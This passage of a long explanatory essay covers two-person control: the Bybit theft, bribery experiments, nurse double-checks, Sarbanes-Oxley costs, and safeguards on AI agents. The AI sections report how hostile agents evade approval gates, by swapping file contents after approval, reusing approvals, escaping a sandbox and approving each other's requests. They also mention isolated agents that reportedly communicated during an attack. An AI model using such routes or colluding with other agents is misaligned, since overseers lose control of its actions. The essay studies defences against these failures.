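Most of the six steps worked. Bybit's staff proposed a legitimate transfer, and the signers approved it freely, without colluding. Each approval was bound to one transaction, because a digital signature is calculated from a transaction's exact contents and can't be moved to another. The blockchain executed what the signers had signed and recorded it publicly. Check Point Research found that the thieves had exploited no flaw in the wallet's program. But the display was false, so the signers' valid approvals were bound to a transaction they had never seen.

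This is the reverse of Patel's payroll trick, where the reviewer saw the right ten lines of code and the danger was a change made afterwards. At Bybit the substitution came before the signatures, so a check for later changes would have found nothing.

### Why more signers would not have helped

The investigators traced the false display to a single supplier. The attackers had changed one website, and every signer who relied on it saw the same false transaction. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits had suggested that the attackers had broken into several signers' own devices. Had that been true, it would have been a reasonable argument for adding signers, because the attackers would have had to compromise another device for each one.

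Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody falsifies the display and every signer believes it. The yearly chance of losing the money this way is then 1 in 1,000, whether there are three signers or thirty. Additional signers help against a dishonest signer or a stolen key, but a false display is an extreme case of correlated failure because it deceives all the honest signers at once.

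The signers' hardware wallets had screens that did not depend on the website and could have shown that the transaction was wrong. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, admitted that he had not fully checked the details on his device, according to *Case Study Bybit Hack*, a lesson from the training company Cyfrin Updraft. The lesson treats this omission as the decisive failure.

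More signers would help if each one checked a separate display. If every signer had an independent 1 in 2 chance of spotting the problem, and one refusal could stop the transfer, three signers would all miss it 1 time in 8, and ten about 1 time in 1,000. Real signers are unlikely to be so independent, since colleagues who have approved many routine transfers together may all have stopped checking. A hardware wallet's small screen may also show an unusual instruction as a string of codes, which a signer could read without understanding.

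Not relying on people to read codes is safer. The system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in which two administrators make the same change independently, suggests one method. Bybit's signers could have entered the amount and destination into a separate program, which would have calculated the expected hash and compared it with the hash on the device. The attackers would then have had to corrupt both programs in the same way.

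A wallet's program can also impose fixed limits, such as sending money only to approved addresses and waiting a day before letting anyone change who controls the wallet. The delay, much like a bank's time lock, might have saved most of the money if someone had been watching the public ledger and had the power to cancel the change. It would also slow legitimate repairs.

Software that detects unusual transactions is a less certain remedy. A security expert told Communications of the ACM that when attackers gain privileged access by deception, their transactions may fit the normal pattern. Two weeks before the theft, Josselin Feist of Trail of Bits predicted that any billion-dollar theft in 2025 would come from a failure of operational security (how people use and protect a system) rather than a flaw in a blockchain program.

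### Four roles for an AI agent

AI agents need approvals bound to exact actions even more than office workers do, because they can change a command or repeat it very quickly. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that takes the power to approve away from the agent. It divides each action among four roles:

- The *planner*, an AI agent, drafts an action, such as a command to delete a file.
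- The *policy gate* compares the action with a fixed set of rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the person does not answer in time, the gate treats the silence as a refusal.
- The *executor* checks that the approval is valid for this exact action and carries it out.
- The *auditor* later reviews the log and reports anything unresolved.

The policy gate is an ordinary program, so an agent cannot persuade it with an explanation. The agent also cannot edit the gate, its rules or the log. The planner can submit a command as text or fill in a structured form that names the operation and the files. With the form, the gate does not have to interpret the many ways of writing the same command.

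Jing assumed that the agent was hostile, or that an outsider had taken it over, and assembled 313 test cases. Of these, 54 were legitimate tasks, 74 were openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised a forbidden action, and 31 tampered with an approval or tried to reuse one. The remaining 32 deliberately broke part of the system to see whether it would fail safely. The main figures for successful attacks come from 117 of the disguised actions, because the other five could not have run on any computer.

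| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Attacks on approvals that it blocked | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | No approval step | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 2 of 27 | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 19 of 31 | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles, and the executor checks the file's exact contents | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 28 of 31 | 0 of 54 |
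| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 28 of 31 | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The last row adds a *sandbox*, an operating-system feature that confines a program to certain files, however its commands are worded. The sandbox does not check approvals. It stopped 27 of the 36 disguised attacks that had passed everything else, about a quarter of the total fall from 115 to 9. The 30.8 percent figure is therefore a better measure of what dividing the roles achieved than the 7.7 percent figure. In a separate test of 88 disguised attacks on the real sandbox, turning it on stopped 45 that ran without it.

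### Exact bytes and single use

The fourth row of the table shows the effect of binding. Checking the file's contents immediately before execution raised the number of blocked attacks on approvals from 19 to 28. It made no difference to disguised attacks, because nobody had changed those files after approval.

In the first version of the system, an approval covered the agent's description of what it intended to do, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and run the new version. Jing tried seven variants of this trick, and two deleted a decoy file. In the corrected version, the gate records a hash of the file's bytes when it approves the action, and both the gate and the executor recalculate the hash before the file runs. None of the seven variants worked against this version.

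Another early version let an agent use the same approval twice. Exact binding does not prevent this, because the repeated action is identical to the first. Paying a £6,000 invoice twice costs £12,000, even though each payment matches the approval. Conditions may also change between uses, so a command to empty a folder that was harmless on Monday could destroy a week's work on Friday. Making every approval single-use raised the share of reuse attacks blocked from 77.8 to 100 percent. The executor itself records that it has used the approval, so a fault in a later step cannot leave it valid.

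Jing found four defects in the system by running attacks against it and none by reviewing the design. One defect made the system refuse actions for the wrong reason, which looked like extra caution in the overall results. Another let an approval be used more than once. This was also easy to miss, because the first use was legitimate and the fault appeared only when someone tried to use the approval again.

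The log also lost entries when several programs wrote to it at the same time. About 10 percent of entries vanished with two programs and 31 percent with eight, so an auditor reading the log would have missed those events. A lock that made the programs take turns eliminated the loss in the tests, but each entry then took about four and a half times as long to write.

The 11.1 percent rate of false denials arose because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of folders where the agent could work. In all six cases, the gate approved a legitimate action and the sandbox then blocked it. Better coordination between the two might remove most of these denials. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 54 legitimate tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 22 percent.

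### How far to trust the benchmark

Jing also tested an instruction that would take much less work to set up, telling AI models to ask permission before doing anything dangerous. Three models from different companies received this instruction and let through between 90 and 100 percent of the 59 disguised attacks Jing showed them. When asked about the same case five times, a model often gave different answers.

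These percentages count a request for confirmation as permission, on the reasoning that an agent working alone might grant its own request. That is a sensible worst case, but a person answering the requests might have stopped many of the attacks. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for keeping the power to approve away from the agent than for concluding that the models ignored their instructions.

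The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who built both the system and the tests and ran everything on a single Windows computer. The 7.7 percent is also partly a prediction, since it relies on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 with usable results (7.6 percent) had some effect. That rate is close to the 7.7 percent, but the five attacks were not the five the model had predicted. One of the attacks that took effect escaped the sandbox and deleted a file on another disk. In a test with the sandbox turned off, two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which had to be restored from a backup.

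The tests did not cover collusion. The gate is a fixed program with no interests of its own, but a company might replace it with a second AI agent to get more flexible judgments. According to an industry analysis Jing cites, agents can approve their own requests by passing them through one another. The log would then show two names even though no independent check took place, as it does when two dishonest officers verify each other's invoices.

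The tests also did not cover the person who answers when the gate refers an action. Jing notes that people can be persuaded, and an agent could describe a dangerous request in reassuring terms. The executor would still run only the exact bytes that the person approved, but the signatures at Bybit guaranteed no more than that. The person therefore needs a display that the agent did not write.

### Access to model weights

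AI developers have begun to use joint approval to protect *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two-party authorization for access to its weights, as one of the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4.

The value of a two-person rule depends on what the second person approves. Permission to "access the weights" for an afternoon would let the holder copy any model to any destination. An approval tied to the exact action would name one model, one purpose and one destination, and would expire after use.

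People cannot approve every access to the weights, because the computers that answer customers' questions read them continually. A developer can instead let only reviewed programs read the weights, so that the second person approves the code. Access then depends on code review, including the hash that ties the approved code to the program on the server. A programmer who could alter that program after review could copy the weights without a second person's approval.

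Outside inspection is also important here, since it took visiting auditors to find the NSA's unlocked racks. Inspectors at an AI company could try to copy a dummy set of weights with only one person's permission, or with an approval that somebody had already used.

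## How much protection a second checker adds

An inspection can show whether a two-person rule is in force, but measuring how much the rule reduces risk is harder. The usual estimate multiplies each person's small probability of turning hostile, which gives a much smaller one. It assumes that the two people turn hostile independently and that neither behaves differently because the other is there. Economists have tested these assumptions in bribery games, and medical researchers have watched pairs of nurses check medicines. More recently, computer scientists have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes.

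### When both people are hostile

Suppose each employee who can approve payments has probability *p* of being hostile. If these probabilities are independent, the probability that two approvers are both hostile is *p*². For *p* = 0.01, the chance that a single approver is hostile is 1 in 100, and the chance that two approvers are both hostile is 1 in 10,000.

Colleagues are rarely so independent. They may resent the same manager, or one may have got the other the job. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent people and 1 for people who are always hostile together or honest together. The probability that both are hostile is then

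*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by ρ gives the amount that correlation adds to the probability that both approvers are hostile. For *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the risk for independent approvers. If one approver is hostile, the chance that the other is hostile too is almost 11 percent, compared with 1 percent if they were independent. The second approver still removes 89 percent of the risk that a single approver would pose, but an independent one would remove 99 percent.

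An employer would struggle to detect a correlation this weak. A company with 1,000 pairs of approvers would expect 0.1 hostile pairs if people were independent and about 1.1 if ρ were 0.1. Even with the correlation, it would have about a one in three chance of having no hostile pairs. The ACFE's figures on losses from collusion can't be used to detect the correlation either, because they include no honest pairs.

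Correlation also reduces what an employer gains from vetting. If better vetting halves *p*, the risk from an independent pair falls to a quarter. With ρ = 0.1, it falls only to about half, because most of the remaining risk comes from what the two people have in common. Pairing people from different departments may then do as much good as another background check.

### Quorums of two and three

The table compares four rules for approving an action. It assumes that each person has a 1 percent chance of being hostile and a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when needed. Both numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that absences are independent.

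| Who must approve | Hostile approval, independent people | Hostile approval, ρ = 0.1 | Legitimate requests blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Both of two people | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 | About 98 |
| Any two of three people | About 1 in 3,400 | Between 1 in 900 and 1 in 300 | About 7 |
| Any one of three people | About 1 in 34 | About 1 in 37 | About 0.1 |

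When two of three approvers must agree, a hostile action goes through if at least two of them are hostile, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. As with the nuclear keyholders, a spare approver creates three possible pairs instead of one, which roughly triples the risk but lets far more legitimate work through. The spare also prevents a single hostile approver from stopping everything by refusing, which is possible under two of two.

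When people's chances of turning hostile are correlated, the two-of-three risk is a range because it depends on how hostile people group together. If they only ever turn in pairs, the risk is three times the two-of-two risk, because three people form three possible pairs. If all three always turn together, the risk is the same as for two of two.

Absences can also be correlated. If all three people take lunch at the same time, both rules block work while they are out, so the spare approver doesn't help. Spare approvers should therefore work at different hours or in a different building.

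A quorum of two from three has another weakness if the person making a request can choose whom to ask. A hostile proposer will ask the more compliant of the two colleagues. Software can choose the approver instead, as managers chose the duty officers for the RGL250 payment device. This works only if the proposer cannot keep withdrawing and resubmitting the request until the software picks the colleague they want.

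The last row of the table describes an organization without a two-person rule, where any of three people can act alone, perhaps so that somebody is always available. Work almost never stops, but the risk of a hostile action is nearly three times that of a single approver.

### When each checker relies on the other

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If two independent checkers each catch 90 percent of errors, the chance that both miss an error is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so together they catch 99 percent.

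Now suppose that each checker takes less care because the other will also look, and catches only 70 percent of errors. Both miss an error with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, so together they catch 91 percent. The organization pays two people to do barely better than one careful person who catches 90 percent. If each catches less than about 68 percent, the pair does worse than that one person. Three independent checkers can slacken even further, to 54 percent each, before their combined rate falls to about 90 percent.

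Slackening and correlation together can make two checkers worse than one careful checker. If each catches 70 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, about 13 percent of errors get past both, so together they catch about 87 percent.

The paperwork doesn't show any of this, because every item has two signatures. A manager who looks only at the combined result might also see nothing wrong with 91 percent. To detect slackening, the manager would have to plant errors and score each checker separately, including the second checker on items the first had already passed.

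### Two officials in a bribery game

These calculations treat *p* as fixed, but people may become more or less willing to do wrong when acting with someone else. Economists have studied this in laboratory experiments on the *four-eyes principle*, the requirement that two people approve a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reported that adding a second official made corruption more common.

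The experiment had 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each round, a client could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse or accept the money. An official who accepted could then do the client a favour, which gave the client 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. The "public" was four other participants in six of the eight sessions and a donation to Doctors Without Borders in the other two. Participants kept the same partners for ten rounds.

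In half of the sessions, two officials decided together, and either could veto the deal. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and tried again. After a second disagreement, they could exchange typed messages for one minute. If they still disagreed, the honest option took effect.

With one official, 25 percent of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two, 47 percent succeeded when each official received the full bribe and 42 percent when they split it. Gaps this large would have been unlikely if the second official had made no difference (*p*-values between 0.002 and 0.042). Because each official held a veto, the success rate could not have risen if the two had acted independently and faced the same bribes.

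The result depends on an unusual feature of the game. A selfish official's best move in any single round was to keep the money and do nothing for the client, so the success rate doesn't distinguish deals that failed because the official was honest from those that failed because the official cheated the briber. Schikora concluded that pairs were better at working out that keeping the bargain would bring more bribes in later rounds. His analysis of the messages also suggested that arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm. Two officials seem to have been better than one at long-term corruption, which matters more at a customs post with regular clients than in guarding a vault against a single theft.

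Pairs also responded more strongly to the size of the bribe. In a statistical model, each extra unit raised the chance of a successful deal by about 6 percentage points with one official and about 11 with two. When the bribe was below five units, pairs were slightly harder to corrupt than individuals, although most of those differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Bribers offered an average of 4.15 units when two officials had to share the money and about 3.2 when there was only one.

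The participants formed only 64 separate groups, so the sample is smaller than the number of participants suggests. They earned an average of 14.37 euros, and the instructions avoided mentioning bribery. An official who risks prison may respond differently to a colleague's argument about profit than they did.

A larger experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015), compared individual and group decisions in China and Germany and found a similar result. The data, published in *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both countries, whether offering or taking bribes. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. All-male groups were the most corrupt in Germany, and mixed groups were the most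 corrupt in China. These differences make it unlikely that deciding together affects every pair of colleagues in the same way.

### Experiments in which a second person helped

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) added the second person on the briber's side instead, so that two people had to agree before they could offer a bribe. Verbel (2024) reports in *Easier Together* that this had no effect when people played once but reduced corruption when they played repeatedly. Schikora had also used a repeated game but found an increase in corruption.

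Schikora's officials could talk to each other, unlike the bribers studied by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested whether this mattered. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and the deal went through only if both accepted. In one version, the officials decided without any contact, and in the other they could chat for 30 seconds first.

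Chatting hardly changed how often each official accepted the bribe, which was 50 percent without it and 52 percent with it, but it made the two officials much better at coordinating. Both accepted in 25 percent of cases without the chat and 41 percent with it, and both rejected in 25 percent without it and 38 percent with it. The 25 percent rate of joint acceptance is exactly what would be expected if the officials decided independently, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Applying the formula for correlated people to the 41 percent rate gives a ρ of roughly 0.6.

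This is a student's seminar paper and deserves limited weight. Its 177 participants received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society from each successful bribe was a blank sheet of paper being torn up. The same people made decisions in several rounds, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported *p*-value of 0.025 suggests. But the paper tests communication directly, whereas the larger experiments also differ in group size and in who decides.

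Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring a second official in a bribery game significantly reduced corruption, because bribers were less certain what it would take to succeed. The benefit disappeared when the game included an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. A second approver protects an organization partly by keeping outsiders uncertain about how to corrupt the process. The insider at Brink's-Mat who identified the two keyholders removed the same kind of uncertainty for the robbers.

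Verbel tested whether people find it easier to do wrong when somebody else shares the responsibility. Without corruption, an official, a citizen and a third person each had 100 units. In one game, the official could accept a bribe from the citizen, which left each of them with 120 units and the third person with 60. In another, the official could produce the same payoffs by embezzling alone. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to choose corruption when it took two people. In a separate survey, most participants called corruption very inappropriate, so they understood the rules. The second person in the experiment was an accomplice who had already made an offer, rather than a checker with a duty to refuse. The result still suggests that a colleague's consent can weaken a person's own reluctance, which would raise both *p* and ρ.

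The experiments give no single figure for how much a second person helps, but they support having approvers record their decisions before they talk to each other. This rule prevents honest approvers from pooling what they know until both have decided, so it suits a bank transfer better than a difficult medical judgment.

### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm the patient, drug and dose before the first nurse gives certain medicines. Studies of this practice provide evidence about mistakes, but they cannot show how well a checker would do against someone trying to deceive them, since neither nurse is trying to deceive the other.

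Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, used observers to follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. Most checks were *primed*, meaning that the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the result, for example by announcing the dose before the second nurse had calculated it. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than when one nurse worked alone.

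Westbrook and colleagues also found fewer and milder errors when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. Voluntary checks may work better because nurses do them when they are worried and paying attention. But careful nurses may also ask for a second opinion more often, and they would have made fewer errors anyway. The observers did not assign checks at random, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

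*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29 percent. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. An independent second nurse who caught 90 percent of the errors left after single-checking would have cut the rate to about 0.3.

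The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only thirteen studies, of widely varying quality. Ten were observational, two were randomized trials and one was a randomized trial in a simulated setting. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checkers made fewer errors than one. Most of the studies that compared single and double checking had not established whether the checks were independent, so it remains possible that independent checks work well but hospitals seldom perform them.

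Simulations show some of the ways a double-check can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught during the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. In the other 15, their check did not cover that step. The two failures need different remedies, because a checklist may help people who skip a step but not people who look at an error and accept it.

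People often skip checks, even in an exercise about safety. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, the item checked most often. Doctors were more likely to notice a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. This is a reason to pair checkers with different training, since a doctor and a nurse would probably share fewer blind spots than two doctors.

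A deliberate error would probably be harder to catch than an honest mistake, because someone who wants the error to pass can choose what to show the checker and when. A suspicious checker might be more alert, but priming works through ordinary trust, and a hostile nurse could announce the wrong dose as casually as an honest nurse would.

### Why extra guards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials quickly posted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. He gave three reasons, which *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) calls common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

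*Common-mode error* covers correlated failures, such as the false display at Bybit, and also faults that an added safeguard introduces. An extra guard, for example, is another insider who might steal. If each of ten guards independently has a 1 percent chance of being a thief, and any of them could steal alone, the chance that at least one is a thief is nearly 10 percent. A second keyholder does not add the same risk, because two-person control gives that person no power to act alone. The risk does arise if the organization hires more people for its two-person teams and lets them hold keys, codes or passes that work without a partner.

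*Social shirking* is the slackening described above, in which people leave the work to one another. In *overcompensation*, people take larger risks because they feel safer. Suppose a bank adds a second approver, and correlation limits the reduction in hostile approvals to 89 percent. If managers feel reassured and raise the largest permitted payment tenfold, the expected loss from a hostile approval at the limit is about 9 percent higher than before.

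Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of a simple security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent and follows from stated assumptions, but not how often real guards behave that way.

Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added other ways that hiring more guards could backfire, such as by damaging guards' sense of being valued members of a team. Interviews with guards gave some evidence of such effects at a few American nuclear power plants. He also noted that the argument proves only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no benefit. This seems right, since in the calculation above, two checkers who each slacken from 90 to 80 percent still catch 96 percent of errors together. Whether a second checker is worth having depends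 on how far people slacken, which an organization has to measure.

### One threat that reaches both keyholders

The robbers at Brink's-Mat and the Northern Bank got past two-person control by frightening both keyholders. If a shared threat like this has probability *c* of reaching and overcoming both people, the chance that the rule fails is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*². With *p* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.001, the result is again about 0.0011. Even a rare threat can therefore account for most of the risk that remains after two-person control.

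The Northern Bank robbery shows how long such a threat can last. Pedersen recounts that the gang seized the two officials' relatives the night before and got into one of the houses by posing as police officers. The next day, both officials worked as usual until the bank closed at six, and the robbers then spent two hours removing £26.5 million. Either man could have spoken to a colleague during the day, but neither knew what was happening to his family.

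At Brink's-Mat, the employee who identified the two guards also supplied a key to the front door and information about the alarm. Two-person control on the vault did not require his consent, so his dishonesty did not reduce the number of honest keyholders. But his help let the gang reach both keyholders together, before either could raise the alarm.

More keyholders help against coercion only if a gang cannot easily find or reach them all. A third approver in another city would have made both robberies harder, unless the robbers could make the first two deceive the third. Choosing the day's keyholders by lot each morning would also help, because kidnappers would have to guess the right pair the night before. Both methods need to be public knowledge, because a gang that learns of them only when the vault fails to open may harm the hostages in frustration.

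### AI models as checkers

An AI model used as a second checker does not get tired and has no relatives who could be kidnapped to coerce it, but two AI models may still share weaknesses. Two copies of one model have had identical training, so an argument that fools the first will probably fool the second. A company might therefore use a second model from a different developer, on the assumption that it has different weaknesses.

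Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* on more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

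A company that compares two models' answers notices a mistake only if the answers differ. Suppose each model is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and the wrong answers random, the two will agree on a wrong answer to a four-option question about 0.3 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, they will agree on a wrong answer about 3.3 percent of the time, ten times as often. The correlation is invented for illustration, but the 60 percent is the measured figure.

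Models also judge one another's work, for instance by scoring answers to open-ended questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of models by the overlap in their mistakes. It found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable. If that trend has continued, choosing a model from a different developer provides less independence now than it did for the models in these studies, which newer systems have replaced.

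Both papers measured honest errors, mostly on questions with known answers. Neither measured how often two models would knowingly approve a harmful plan. Two people usually need a shared motive or an agreement before both act with hostility. Copies of one model share whatever tendencies their training produced, so if one copy is hostile in some situation, the others may well be too, without any contact between them. ρ could then be close to 1. This is an inference from how the models are made, and nobody has measured ρ for hostility.

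Communication between checkers may add to the problem. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Horten's officials needed only 30 seconds of chat to coordinate. So before a company counts two agents as separate checkers, it should look for any file, tool or message channel that both can write to.

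A company can estimate the correlation between its two models' errors more easily than a hospital can for its nurses. It can plant faults in several thousand plans, have each model review the plans separately, and count how often both miss the same fault. Suppose each model misses 10 percent of the faults. If both miss 1 percent, their errors are independent, but if both miss 8 percent, the second model catches only a fifth of what gets past the first.

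## What the controls cost in time, workarounds and morale

Whether a second checker is worth having depends partly on the money and staff time it takes. Salaries and audit fees are the easiest to count. Staff also wait for approvals and lose time when a control wrongly refuses them. They find ways around the controls they dislike most, and a control that people routinely bypass protects very little while still costing money.

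### Minutes, waits and refusals

A check takes up the reviewer's time and can leave other people idle while they wait for it, and a false denial creates extra work for everyone involved. Suppose a company makes 100 payments in an eight-hour day, and a finance manager spends three minutes approving each one. The manager clears the queue after four hours and again after eight, so the average wait is two hours. Five of the payments leave somebody unable to work until the approval arrives, perhaps because a supplier won't unload a delivery before being paid. The manager also wrongly refuses two payments, and each takes 45 minutes of staff time to put right.

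The table compares this arrangement with two others. All the numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that delays and false denials are equally common among large payments.

| Arrangement | Checking | Staff idle | Correcting false denials | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment, queue cleared twice a day | 5 hours | 10 hours | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Every payment, queue cleared hourly | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 hours |
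| Only the 20 largest payments, queue cleared hourly | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.3 hours | 1.8 hours |

In the first row, idle time is twice the checking time, but a company that counted only the manager's hours would miss it. Clearing the queue hourly removes most of the idle time but interrupts the manager eight times a day instead of twice. If the manager needs ten minutes to regain concentration after each interruption, the change adds an hour and still saves six and a half. The third arrangement takes by far the least time, but it leaves 80 payments unchecked.

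Interruptions also mattered in a study of a much smaller check, logging in to a computer. Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, asked 23 employees of a US government organization to record every log-in for 24 hours. They logged in an average of 23 times each, and 48 of the 528 attempts (9.1 percent) failed, half of them because of typing mistakes. These were mostly false denials, since the employees were authorized to use the systems.

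The researchers calculated that typing a username and a password that met the organization's rules took about ten seconds, or less than four minutes a day at 23 log-ins. But employees complained of losing their train of thought, and some had forgotten what they meant to do by the time they logged in. If each log-in also took away one minute of concentration, the daily total would be about 27 minutes. Several participants had logged in less often than they expected, which suggests that the burden felt larger than the number of log-ins would indicate. The study covered a single day and a small sample of volunteers, most of them researchers with a computing background, so the averages may not hold elsewhere.

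### What Sarbanes-Oxley costs companies

The best data on the cost of financial controls come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess its financial controls every year, including how it divides duties. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. Companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million are exempt from the auditor's check, as are some other small or young companies.

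The $75 million line is useful to researchers because companies slightly above it are otherwise much like those slightly below. In the act's early years, smaller American companies could delay complying with Section 404 altogether. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used that delay as a natural experiment and found that compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously but imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. A share price reflects both the benefits and the costs that investors expect from a rule, so the fall suggests they expected the costs to outweigh the benefits for small firms.

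The latest official figures are in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In a sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's check between 2019 and 2023, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditors for early practice. After allowing for revenue, GAO found that companies subject to the check paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies.

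Companies also spend money on their own testing and paperwork. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti in which companies with revenues of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, while those above $10 billion spent around $1.8 million. A company with $1 billion in revenue that spends $1 million is using 0.1 percent of it, while one with $10 billion that spends $1.8 million is using less than 0.02 percent. Small companies complain more because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size.

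Other estimates are higher. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors compared companies on either side of the $75 million line from 2004 to 2015. They reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that companies subject to the auditor's check had 25 percent higher overheads and paid 50 percent higher audit fees. Regulators had predicted that costs would fall as companies gained experience. Costs fell in 2009 and 2010, but rose again from 2011 after regulators began looking more closely at how auditors tested controls. Accounting Today's *Audit fee increases don't lead to better audit quality, says study* reports an average fee increase of 107.8 percent for the smaller companies subject to the check. The studies cover different years and companies, so the percentages cannot simply be averaged, but they all point to a substantial cost.

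The benefit of the auditor's check is less clear. McCallen and her colleagues found no evidence that it made accounts more reliable. In GAO's sample of 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts, 73 percent of those exempt from the check reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of those subject to it. But exempt companies tend to be smaller and younger, which could explain the gap. GAO also cites a 2023 study of companies that later corrected their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at only 34 percent of these companies and had approved the controls at the rest.

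This evidence is about paying an outsider to check the controls, so we can learn little from it about the value of the controls themselves. It doesn't support letting one clerk record, approve and pay the same invoice.

### The compliance budget

Staff who find a control too slow usually work around it rather than campaign against it, often with the best intentions. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that people weigh a rule's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, as well as those they think it has for their employer. Each person will put up with a limited amount of trouble, the *compliance budget*, and beyond that starts to evade the rules.

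The presentation *Designing for the Human Element in Security* divides interference with a person's work into failed tasks, delays and having to start again. It adds that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and that the perceived burden builds up from one rule to the next.

Because the burden of security rules adds up, a new control can weaken an old one. Suppose an employee will tolerate 15 minutes of security work a day, and the existing rules take 13. A new rule that takes six minutes brings the total to 19, so the employee will probably drop whichever rule is easiest to evade, even if it is the most valuable. A manager who checked only whether staff followed the new rule would think the change had worked. These numbers are invented, and the daily limit is a way to explain what people said in interviews, not something that can be measured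 directly. It still explains noncompliance better than laziness does, because it predicts that people will follow a rule that takes little effort.

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, studied workarounds on a larger scale at an energy company with staff in Britain and the United States. In interviews, 50 percent of employees said they shared passwords so that colleagues could get into systems they needed for work, and 53 percent admitted to carrying sensitive files on unencrypted personal memory sticks. The company issued encrypted sticks, but employees found them slow, and some were too small for the files.

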